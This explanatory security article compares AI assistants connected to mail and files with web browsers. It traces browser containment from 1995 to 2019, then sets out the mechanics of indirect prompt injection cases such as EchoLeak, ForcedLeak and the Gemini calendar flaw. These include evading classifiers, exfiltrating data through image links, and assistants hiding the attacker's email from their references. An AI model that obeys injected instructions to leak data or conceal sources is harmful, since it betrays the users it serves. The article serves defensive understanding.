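# AI applications as targets for attackers, and how their access to data widens the damage

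## What an AI application can reach, and why an attacker would care

An AI application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a language model together with the software around it: its tools, the accounts a user has connected to it, the data it stores and the interface where the user reads its answers. Engineers call an application an agent when it takes actions through its tools, often several in a row without a person directing each step. Security specialists first discussed how criminals might use these systems to write phishing emails and how defenders might use them to sift through logs. They now treat the systems as targets too, because one program may have access to a person's mail, files and source code while it also reads text written by strangers.

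### One request, from the user to the mailbox and back

Suppose a user types "summarise today's mail". The application puts this request at the end of a longer text, after the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and perhaps some notes about the user from earlier sessions. The model reads this text and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox itself, but it can write a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and its settings (here, a search for messages that arrived today). Ordinary code in the application then picks out that line and carries it out.

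The code sends the search to a connector, which lets an AI application use another service with the user's permission. OpenAI added one for Apple's iCloud on October 27, 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list finding emails and catching up on an inbox among the connector's uses. The mail service checks that the user has authorised the connection and returns the messages. The application adds them below the original request and runs the model again on the whole text.

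At this point the model is processing outside text, and anyone who knows the user's address could have written part of it without having an account with the application. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats people who plant content for an agent to find as a separate class of attacker, because the user may fetch the malicious text without ever dealing with the attacker.

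On its second run the model produces either the summary or another tool call, and data can leave through either. The tool call is the more obvious route. The iCloud connector that searches and reads mail can also send it, according to an October 2026 item that appears alongside MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025). The summary can also leak data if it includes an image or a link. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image or one made when the user clicks a link. A web address can contain arbitrary text, so if the application displays an image whose address ends in a string of private data, whoever runs the image's web server receives that string. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration,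 and Willison's lethal trifecta is a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a means of exfiltration.

Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 so that developers need not write a new link for every pair of application and service. MCP's *Architecture* page distinguishes three roles. The host is the AI application. It runs several clients, one for each connection, and each client exchanges messages with a server, a program that provides access to some resource. One server may run on the user's own machine and offer files and code, while another passes requests to a company on the internet. The host controls which connections exist, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's decisions about authorisation, so security depends heavily on the host. Willison complains that MCP encourages people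 to combine tools from different sources. Many of those tools give access to private data, and often the same ones bring in text that an attacker could have written.

A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put input in or take data out. For the mail summary, input comes in through the inbox, and data can leave through the sending tool and the image loader. If the user connects a calendar, anyone who can send them an invitation can also put input into the system. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) examine an agent's model, memory, tools and other parts one by one and argue that each added capability directly enlarges the agent's attack surface.

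### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose one of today's messages contains a sentence meant for the assistant rather than the user. If the application acts on it as though the user had typed it, the sender has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The attack works because the language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's message as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. From that sequence, it computes what is likely to come next.

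Databases once had a weakness that looks much the same. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and many early websites built each query by inserting a visitor's typed text directly into it. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the program send the query with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. The database determines the command before it uses the text, so the text can only fill the blank.

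Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In his example, a candidate hides an instruction in his CV, and the model that scores CVs for a recruiter follows it and gets him an interview. Developers can mark which parts of the text are data and train models to prioritize instructions outside those parts, which makes such attacks less likely to succeed. David C describes these measures as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and he thinks it very possible that the problem will never be fully mitigated. He limits the claim to current models, so a different architecture might not have this problem.

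Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying problem in both. He and David C both trace the flaw to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but David C considers the comparison dangerous because he worries that web developers who recognise the name will expect the same fix to work. Willison also doubts that anyone has a reliable way to prevent the attack. He notes that a model does not do exactly the same thing every time. A defence that held in testing may therefore fail later, and an attacker whose first message had no effect can send another.

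The assistant is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with high privilege that a less privileged attacker induces to act for him. The stranger cannot open the mailbox, but the assistant can, and the stranger's text gets it to use that access for him. Developers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to focus on limiting what the deputy can do once someone has confused it.

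People often confuse jailbreaking with indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules, whereas the user is the victim of an indirect prompt injection. Willison finds that developers who miss this difference tend to dismiss the whole subject because they see an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem.

AI applications also have ordinary software bugs. The code between model and tool may fail to check a file path, or may pass text straight to a command line. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws, across 11 software frameworks, that could let an attacker run arbitrary code. A developer can remove such a bug by correcting the faulty lines, but a prompt injection may succeed even when all the software works as designed. The two can combine when an injected message leads the model to write a tool call and a carelessly written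 tool runs the contents as a program. Dehghantanha therefore advises developers to treat the model's output as untrusted code and check it before running it. Attackers can also use conventional methods such as phishing. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a single phishing link could have been enough.

### Privilege and blast radius

The harm an attacker can do through a program depends on the program's privilege, meaning what it may read and do. An AI application usually inherits its privilege from the person who runs it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*, each user's existing Google or Microsoft permissions still apply when ChatGPT opens a connected app. This rule stops the assistant from opening a colleague's private folder, but not the user's own folders, which are what an attacker targeting that user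 wants.

People also give agents more access than they realize. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb asked Muse, Meta's personal agent, to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace. Muse sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb had chosen "allow always", believing the agent would check with him first. No attacker was involved, but one who had taken over the agent would have had the same standing permission.

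The blast radius of a flaw is everything an attacker can read, change or send after exploiting it. For an agent, David C defines it as the worst that could happen if the developer had given the attacker the agent's tools directly. It can extend well past the accounts a user has connected. In *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, told Tom's Guide that an agent with access to an inbox can potentially reset the passwords of banking and shopping accounts. Bhargava sells protection against such risks, so his warning deserves some skepticism, but many sites do email a reset link to the address on file when anyone requests one.

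### The argument in four premises

The case that attackers should turn their attention to AI applications rests on four premises.

1. Attackers weigh gain against cost.
2. Access that used to lie in many separate programs now lies in one.
3. That program reads what strangers write.
4. Many people use the same product, so a flaw that an attacker finds once will work against many of them.

Google's evidence on attackers' costs and benefits bears directly on the claim that they weigh gain against cost. The gain need not be financial, since a spy agency may value one diplomat's calendar above a million card numbers.

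An AI assistant can bring access to many services together in one place. In July 2026, OpenAI's directory of ChatGPT plugins included Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint, Slack, Teams and Salesforce. A Google account already puts mail, files and calendar behind one password, and a laptop has always held most of its owner's work. The assistant adds access across rival companies' services, and it may act on what it reads.

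OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are always on, have their own computers, and work across whatever apps the user connects (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Since December 2, 2026, they can sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026) adds that a dot then stays signed in until the session expires. It also reports that OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Vendors will find it hard to cut back this access because it is a large part of what they sell. *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (CBS News) notes that more access can make a personal agent more capable.

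Any AI application connected to a mailbox reads what strangers write. An assistant confined to its owner's private notes would be a much less useful target. Dots are exposed more constantly because they watch connected mail and calendars without waiting for a request, so a stranger's message can reach the model even on a day when the user has asked for nothing.

Usage figures for AI applications are large but need careful reading. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports figures from an OpenAI briefing of more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal) reports an OpenAI product lead's claim that the weekly count had grown by about 200 million in two months. These totals include people who have not connected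 a mailbox or any other data. Microsoft 365 Copilot is smaller but probably more relevant, because it works with an employer's mail and documents. *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento* (Punto Informatico) reports Microsoft's figure of more than 30 million paid licences in July 2026. According to *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* (Mint), by October Microsoft's chief executive was claiming over five times as many daily Copilot users as a year before, and more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a Microsoft product for managing them. All of these figures come from the vendors, and none of them counts connected mailboxes, which would be more useful to an attacker.

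### Expected gain, with a worked example

A simple formula joins the premises together:

G = p × V × N − C

Here G is the attacker's expected gain, p is the chance that the attack works on any one person, V is the value of what it then reaches, N is the number of people targeted, and C is the total cost of finding the flaw, building the attack and delivering it. Gathering access in one program raises V, and a product's popularity raises N. C is lower when the program reads text from strangers, because the attacker can deliver the attack in an email, which costs almost nothing to send.

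This example compares two flaws, using purely illustrative numbers. The first is in a document viewer that runs in a sandbox, an enclosure enforced by code that limits what a program can reach even after an attacker takes it over. The flaw works on 10% of the people who receive the file and gives the attacker only the open document, worth $5 to them. The second flaw is in an assistant. It works on only 2% of people but gives the attacker the mailbox ($90), the drive ($50), the calendar ($10) and the code ($50), worth $200 in total. The last two rows of the table change only the privilege.

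| Flaw in | p | V | N | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document viewer in a sandbox | 10% | $5 | 10,000 | $20,000 | −$15,000 |
| Assistant with mailbox, drive, calendar and code | 2% | $200 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Document viewer without a sandbox | 10% | $100 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Assistant with drive and calendar only | 2% | $60 | 10,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 |

The attack on the fully connected assistant works a fifth as often as the one on the sandboxed viewer, but it is still profitable because it reaches forty times as much. The attack on the assistant would break even at a success rate of 1%. A viewer without a sandbox, which can read the files and code on the user's disk, is clearly a more profitable target than the assistant, and an assistant without access to mail or code is not worth attacking at this price. The formula is not specific to AI, and an assistant,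 like any other program, becomes a good target when it has a lot of privilege.

The formula also wrongly treats its terms as independent. The more people an attacker targets, the sooner somebody notices. A company that runs its assistant on its own servers can then fix the flaw for every user at once, while a flaw in a viewer remains on every computer whose owner skips updates. Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the published exfiltration flaws he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Quick fixes shorten the time a mass campaign has to make money, and may push attackers towards a few valuable victims instead. With N at 1, and the same 2% chance and $20,000 cost, the prize has to be worth more than $1 million, as some companies' source code surely is.

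## How web browsers became a prime target and were contained, 1995 to 2019

Web browsers attracted attackers for the same reasons, long before anyone connected an AI assistant to a mailbox. Nearly every personal computer has a browser, which downloads pages written by strangers and runs the programs in them. The browser also keeps the user logged in to websites. When someone logs in to a bank, the bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a short string that the browser sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to retype the password. An attacker who controls the browser can therefore act in every account where the user is logged in.

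Reaching victims was cheap too. In 2008, *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, put the price of a web domain with a valid security certificate at about $5. An earlier study had drawn a quarter of a million people to a page for about $50. The attacker also needed a flaw that the browser's maker had not yet patched, which surely cost more. With all three, the attacker could usually take over a visitor's computer.

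### The same-origin policy

Netscape Navigator 2.0, first released as a beta in September 1995, was the first browser to run JavaScript, a language for small programs inside web pages. Without some limit, a script on a stranger's page could have opened the user's webmail in another window and read it, because the browser would have attached the user's cookie as usual. Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy* traces the limit to that version of Netscape. Under the policy, a script from one origin may not read or change a document from another. The aim, according to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

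An origin has three parts, which Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, set down as an internet standard. The scheme is the protocol, such as http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the full name of the server, and the port is a numbered channel on it (80 for http and 443 for https, unless the address gives another). Two addresses share an origin only if all three parts match. Suppose a script is running on a shop's page, whose scheme is https, whose host is shop.example.com and whose port is 443:

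| Scheme | Host | Port | Can the script read a page there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| https | shop.example.com | 443 | Yes |
| https | shop.example.com | 8443 | No, the port differs |
| https | news.example.com | 443 | No, the host differs |
| http | shop.example.com | 80 | No, the scheme and port differ |

The scheme matters because an attacker who controls the network, perhaps in a café, can alter a page sent over an unencrypted connection. If browsers ignored the scheme, an altered page from the shop could read the shop's encrypted pages. The rest of the address, after the host and port, is not part of the origin. If a university puts all its students' pages on one host, they all have the same origin, which Barth concedes might not be desirable.

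The policy restricts reading much more than sending. A page may show images and run scripts from any origin, and it may send information to any origin. Barth points out that blocking requests between origins would stop people from following links. Some early browsers also tried to stop private data from leaving. One method was taint tracking, in which the browser marks sensitive data and follows it wherever it goes, but developers found this difficult to implement at the time. So browsers relied on keeping untrusted scripts away from private data. They never fully blocked pages from sending data out, which is the third part of what Willison later called the lethal trifecta.

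### Two ways round the policy

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code to run under a legitimate site's origin. Suppose a hospital's website displays patients' comments and inserts each one into the page unchecked. The attacker posts a comment containing a script. Every visitor's browser receives the script from the hospital, treats it as the hospital's own, and lets it read whatever the visitor can see on the site, which may include medical records. The browser is working as designed, and the mistake is in the hospital's code, which mixed a stranger's text into its own page much as early websites mixed visitors' text into SQL queries.

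A site can prevent cross-site scripting by converting the characters that begin a script into harmless text, but it has to do so everywhere it displays text from outside. Many sites evidently miss some of these places. Cross-site scripting has ranked first or second every year since 2020 on the list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American research organisation, as Iqbal (2026) notes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*.

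Cross-site request forgery works without hostile code on the target site. A user who is logged in to a bank visits the attacker's page, where a script submits a hidden form to the bank's transfer page. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, and a bank that checks only the cookie makes the transfer. The same-origin policy stops the attacker from reading the bank's reply, but the attack doesn't depend on it. The browser is a confused deputy, like the mail assistant that follows a stranger's instructions. The usual defence is for the bank to put a secret random token in its own form and reject any request that lacks it. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the bank's form, so the page cannot supply the token.

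### The sandbox of 2008

A browser's rules about origins are only as reliable as the code that enforces them. Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as a single block, so the code that interpreted web pages had all the browser's privileges, and often all the user's. An error in the image decoder could let a hostile page run its own code on the computer, and the attacker could then ignore the rules about origins. Google's developers conceded in the Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size, and they planned for the errors they would miss.

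In 2008, Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, had two main parts. The rendering engine parsed pages, decoded images and ran JavaScript. It contained most of the browser's complexity, with about a million lines of code, and ran in a sandbox. The browser kernel, with about 700,000 lines, stored cookies and passwords, used the network and drew on the screen. Windows checks a program's security token when the program tries to open a file, and the rendering engine ran with a restricted token that failed almost every such check. To use anything outside the sandbox, the engine had to send a request to the browser kernel.

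File uploads show how the kernel decides what the engine can access. People attach files to webmail, so the engine needs some access to the disk. When the user clicks the upload button, the kernel itself displays the list of files, records which one the user chose, and lets that instance of the engine upload it. A hostile page that has taken over the engine can still request the user's tax return, but the kernel will refuse because the user never picked it.

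A flaw discovered before Chrome's first release tested this design. Barth and colleagues learned that the library Chromium used to read XML, a format for structured data, would fetch any address named in a document and insert the contents into the page. When they built an attack on this flaw, the kernel blocked it from fetching a file from the user's disk. The kernel still fetched pages from other websites, because blocking those requests would also have blocked ordinary images from other sites.

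Barth and colleagues also classified the 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code, and 38 of those (70%) would have been in Chromium's sandboxed part. Another 11 would have been in the kernel. Eight of the 11 came from poorly checked requests to the operating system. A browser has to make such requests somewhere, so further sandboxing would not have helped. They acknowledge that the count is only a rough guide, since a single entry for Firefox could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. They were also Google employees judging their own design against flaws in competitors' products.

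The design protected the computer much better than it protected the user's accounts. The kernel treated all websites as one party, so an attacker who took over the rendering engine could still get every site's cookies and the user's saved passwords. The browser also ran plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox, with the user's full privileges, so that existing plug-ins would keep working.

### One process per site

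That gap mattered more as people moved their mail, documents and money onto websites. An attacker's page could load a bank's page in a frame, and Chrome would run both pages in the same process (a running program with its own area of memory). A flaw in the rendering engine could then expose the bank's data to the attacker.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that requires no flaw in the browser. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. Wrong guesses leave faint traces, and a script with a precise enough clock can use them to work out what is in its process's memory. Browser makers responded by making the clocks available to scripts less precise. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, did not consider this effective, because scripts can build their own clocks and amplify timing differences. They assumed that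 a hostile page could read everything in its own process, so they kept other sites' data out of that process.

Under Site Isolation, Chrome locks each page process to one site. If a news page contains a frame from an advertiser's site, Chrome runs the frame in a separate process and combines the finished images on the screen. A site is broader than an origin because it includes every host under one registered domain. The engineers chose to isolate sites rather than origins to avoid breaking old pages that relied on an exception to the same-origin policy. The exception, which Ruderman describes, lets a script shorten its page's host to the parent domain so that it can share data with another host under that domain. Up to 13.4% of page loads used this exception.

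Separate processes are not enough by themselves, because a hostile page can request a bank statement as though it were an image. The image won't display, but the statement will already be in the page's memory. Chrome therefore examines responses from other sites before they reach the process and holds back HTML, XML and JSON, the formats most likely to carry private data. Servers often mislabel their files, so Chrome also checks the beginning of each one to confirm its type. With this check, it blocks under 1% of responses, compared with 20% if it relied on the label alone.

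An attacker who has taken over a page process can also make it misreport which site it is handling. The privileged browser process, which does the job of the 2008 kernel, keeps its own record of each process's site and checks requests for cookies, passwords and other stored data against that record. An uncompromised process does not request another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut down the process that sent it.

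The work took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Memory use was a serious worry because every process has some overhead. Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018. At the median, the number of page processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process had less to do and used about half as much memory as before. Chrome's total memory use rose by 9 to 13% (from 610 to 685 megabytes at the median), and pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. A page full of frames from other sites could use far more memory when opened alone, up to 89% more in their laboratory tests.

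In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome's developers received nine reports of flaws that let one site bypass the same-origin policy. They received two in the six months after, and Site Isolation already contained both. These numbers are small, and some bug hunters had probably turned to other targets. For example, they found 14 bugs that exposed images or media from other sites, which Site Isolation does not protect.

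Site Isolation became generally available on desktop computers with Chrome 67, in 2018, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation* page. On Android, Google limited the protection to sites where users log in with a password, and to devices with at least two gigabytes of memory, Computerworld reported. Mozilla began work on its own version for Firefox in April 2018 but didn't start releasing it until 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021).

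### The Rule of 2

Chrome's security team also wrote a rule for new code. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lets developers combine at most two of three conditions: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can use many of these mistakes to take control of the program. In March 2019, about 125 of the 130 critical bugs on Chromium's public list seemed to involve memory corruption.

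Each permitted pair leaves out one condition:

| Permitted pair | Condition left out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input, unsafe language | High privilege | A decoder written in C opens an image from a web page inside a sandbox |
| Untrustworthy input, high privilege | Unsafe language | A parser written in Rust, a memory-safe language, reads JSON data in the browser process |
| Unsafe language, high privilege | Untrustworthy input | C++ code reads data from Chrome's component updater after a cryptographic check that Google supplied them |

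In the image example, the sandboxed decoder passes on a plain grid of pixels, so the privileged process never has to parse the original file. The grid is so simple that an attacker has little room to hide anything in it.

The team generally refuses new features that meet all three conditions, although some older code still does. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and notes that it resembles his lethal trifecta. Meta has since adapted the rule for AI agents.

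### Labels, patches and extensions

These measures label data by origin and rely on code outside the attacked component to enforce the limit. The label can be a scheme, host and port, the site to which Chrome locks a process, or a cryptographic signature. The 2008 sandbox used a cruder label that distinguished only between the web and the user. Early browsers checked origins in the same code that parsed pages, so the check stopped a hostile script but not an attacker who had taken over the parser. Site Isolation later moved much of this checking to another process.

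The checks mostly don't depend on a page's content. Even if an attacker fills a page with claims to be the bank, the browser process still goes by the address it loaded the page from. Iqbal argues that AI browsers lose this protection when they give a model the page as plain text or a screenshot.

Containment reduced the harm a single flaw could do, but flaws kept appearing. Browsers still need frequent patches, partly because an attacker inside a sandbox can look for a second flaw to escape it. Chromium admits that its networking process on Windows breaks the Rule of 2, because it runs C++ code on untrustworthy data, by default without a sandbox. Site Isolation also needed repairs. According to Oskov in PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Google had recently fixed ways to bypass it in Chrome's payment and caching features, among others.

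Browser extensions, which people install to block advertisements or manage passwords, kept broad privileges throughout this period. Many can read every site the user visits. They used to fetch data through scripts placed inside ordinary web pages, and Chrome could not distinguish those requests from those of an attacker who had taken over the page. It therefore had to let in responses from any site that an active extension could reach. Reis and colleagues were moving these requests into the extensions' own processes when they published in 2019. The change keeps a hostile page from using an extension's access, but anyone who gains control of the extension still gets that access.

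## Assistants connected to mail and documents, 2023 to 2026

Prompt injection looked like a nuisance while chatbots had access to almost nothing. In September 2022, Twitter users derailed a bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to reply to posts about remote work, and got it to accept blame for the Challenger disaster. Willison named the attack that month. The bot held no private data and could only post, so the worst outcome was embarrassment for its owner.

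In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described a more serious version in *Not what you've signed up for* and named it indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, they used Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Hidden text on the page made the assistant try to coax the user into revealing their name. In a test application they built, an email containing injected instructions made a mail assistant send copies of that email to the user's contacts.

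Commercial products soon had the access that such attacks need. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. Two months later the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page read through one plugin could make ChatGPT fetch the user's email through another. Google connected its chatbot Bard to Gmail, Docs and Drive that September, and Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to large companies in November.

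Rehberger and two colleagues attacked Bard's new connections almost at once. They used a shared document whose instructions led Bard to put the user's conversation into the address of an image. Google allowed the page to load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted Google Apps Script, a service on which anyone can run small programs. The researchers ran a program there that received the conversation when the page loaded the image. Google fixed the flaw in October 2023. In August 2024, Rehberger published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email or a document and required the user to click a link.

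### What the user can technically open

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, it searches the organisation's data for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model reads. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists the places it searches: the employee's mailbox and OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Copilot reaches them all through Microsoft Graph, a single interface to an organisation's Microsoft data. The search covers whatever the employee has permission to open, which is often more than the employee knows about.

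Suppose someone in finance opens a folder of salary data to the whole company so an auditor can get in, then forgets to undo the change. For years nothing happens, because nobody else knows the folder exists. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* describes how overshared libraries, stale project sites and old external links often stayed buried until someone searched for them. Many small admin teams thought they could finish cleaning up permissions after giving staff Copilot. But Copilot may search the salary folder whenever an employee's question seems related to it, and the permission check passes because the folder is open to everyone.

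SharePoint's ordinary search box could already find such a folder, but the assistant makes it easier to stumble on, and an attacker who controls the assistant can use it to search. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five of a company's 1,000 employees need the salary file. If only those five can open it, an attacker who gets control of one random employee's assistant has a 0.5% chance of reaching the file, and one who controls 20 assistants has a chance of about 10%. If every employee can open the file, the attacker can reach it through any one assistant.

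### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found that an attacker could use this access against the employee by sending a single email. The lab named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The lab reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The email first had to reach the model. Copilot reads a message only if its search selects it as relevant, and an outsider can't know what the victim will ask. Ravia and his team assumed, without being sure, that the search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Such a search turns the question into an embedding too and returns the passages closest to it, so a short email on one subject comes up only for questions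 near that subject.

A search of this kind splits a long email into chunks, each with its own embedding. The team wrote one long email that repeated its instructions under headings on many common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave. In an invented example where each heading matches 3% of an employee's questions, 20 headings that don't overlap would match 60%. Ravia gives no retrieval rate but reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

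Microsoft ran a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, that should have stopped the email before the model read it. The team addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let them through. Ravia partly blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but concedes that text that reads like normal instructions to a colleague is inherently hard to detect.

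To get data out, the instructions in the retrieved email led the model to choose the most sensitive item in its context (all the text it was processing at that moment) and write it into a web address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation the model uses to format text. It missed links written a second way, with the address on a line of its own. It also missed images written that way, which were more useful to an attacker because a browser loads an image without waiting for a click.

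The browser should have blocked the image. A web page can give the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the page may load images. Microsoft's list included several of its own services but not the attacker's domain. The researchers found a SharePoint feature that would fetch an outside address, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The victim's browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

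Copilot normally shows which messages and files it used. The email included a request that its reader never refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the references, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything.

Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the finding on June 11. Ravia does not say which steps of the attack Microsoft blocked. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also says Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, likewise says nobody had used it outside the laboratory, but it cites Aim Labs for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

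Aim Labs, which had developed a product to stop such attacks, called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application. The victim did not have to click a link or open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The attacker got only what was in the model's context at the time, such as earlier chat and the passages the search had fetched, not the entire mailbox at once. Ravia's conclusion that the attack completely compromised Copilot's "data integrity" is odd, since the attack copied data and altered none.

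Ravia argues that this kind of attack deserves its own name, "LLM scope violation", for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He draws a parallel with memory errors, where programmers had long spoken of buffer overflows in general, but in his view singling out one kind, the stack overflow, led to a specific defence against it. Willison (2025) instead saw the attack as an extended variant of one that had already appeared in a dozen products.

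The attack sent data out by a method much like the one Rehberger's team had used in 2023 to get past Google's list of approved domains. The newer part was that Copilot's own search brought the stranger's email into the conversation. Ravia notes that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious material or the attacker could take only very restricted data.

### The lethal trifecta

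None of the permissions that Copilot had was unreasonable. An assistant for office work has to read the employee's files, and it has to read incoming mail, and its answers are better with pictures. Willison's lethal trifecta explains why the combination was dangerous all the same. Removing any one of its three parts stops the theft, but each removal has a price:

| Part of the trifecta | In EchoLeak | What users lose without it |
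|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mail, files and chats that Copilot could fetch for the employee | Answers about the company's own work |
| Untrusted content | An email from outside the company | Summaries of mail from customers and suppliers |
| A way out | An image request that Teams forwarded | Some images in answers |

Willison found that vendors usually fix flaws that let attackers steal data through an assistant by blocking the route by which the data leaves. They probably choose this fix because it makes the assistant far less limited than removing anything else the attack depends on.

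The trifecta describes theft but leaves out sabotage. An attacker can make an assistant cancel a meeting or delete a file without any way to send data out, as long as the assistant reads untrusted content and has a tool that can make the change. The trifecta also does little to help developers recognise its three parts in unfamiliar forms, such as those that appeared over the following year.

### Later cases, September 2025 to August 2026

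The table lists EchoLeak and five later findings. Entry point, data and exit correspond to the three parts of the trifecta. The dates in the first column are publication dates.

| Case | Entry point | Data reached | Exit | Clicks needed | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), June 2025 | Email | Chat history and whatever Copilot fetched | Image request through Teams | None | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
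| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce), September 2025 | Public web form | Sales leads, including email addresses | Image request to a lapsed domain | None | By September 8, 2025 | None reported |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal), January 2026 | Link that fills in the prompt | Personal details, recent files, past conversations | Web requests by Copilot | One | By January 13, 2026 | No evidence of any |
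| Gemini calendar flaw, January 2026 | Calendar invitation | Private meetings | New calendar event | None | By publication | None reported |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Skill file that the user uploads | OneDrive and SharePoint files | Image in a Teams message | The user must open the message | None reported | None reported |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), June 2026 | Link that fills in the search | Mail, calendar and files | Image request through Bing | One | Early June 2026 | None observed |

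Security researchers found all six, and several of those researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. "None reported" is weaker evidence than a vendor's denial, because an attack that leaves no visible trace may go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

ForcedLeak began with a contact form on a company's website. Salesforce makes software for keeping customer records, and its Web-to-Lead feature turns each completed form into a sales lead that the company's AI agent can read. An attacker's instructions, submitted through the form, could sit in the database until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent then gathered the email addresses of other leads and put them into the address of an image. Noma Security reported the flaw to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and it had a severity score of 9.4, according to The Hacker News (2025). Willison called it a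 classic lethal trifecta bug.

An innocent question also triggered Miggo Security's attack on Google's Gemini. The Hacker News reports that the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the private ones into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event.

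The stolen data never left Google Calendar, so a filter that looked for suspicious web addresses would have found nothing. Praetorian, another security company quoted in the same article, concludes from its own work that any field, log or file a language model can write to could be used to take data out. Many assistants can write to at least one of these.

### Links that type for the user

Reprompt and SearchLeak both required the user to click a link, but it was a genuine Microsoft link. Many AI products let a link contain a question, which the application enters and runs as a prompt when the page opens. Developers use this feature for convenience, but it also lets an attacker write the prompt, and nothing indicates to the model that the user didn't write it.

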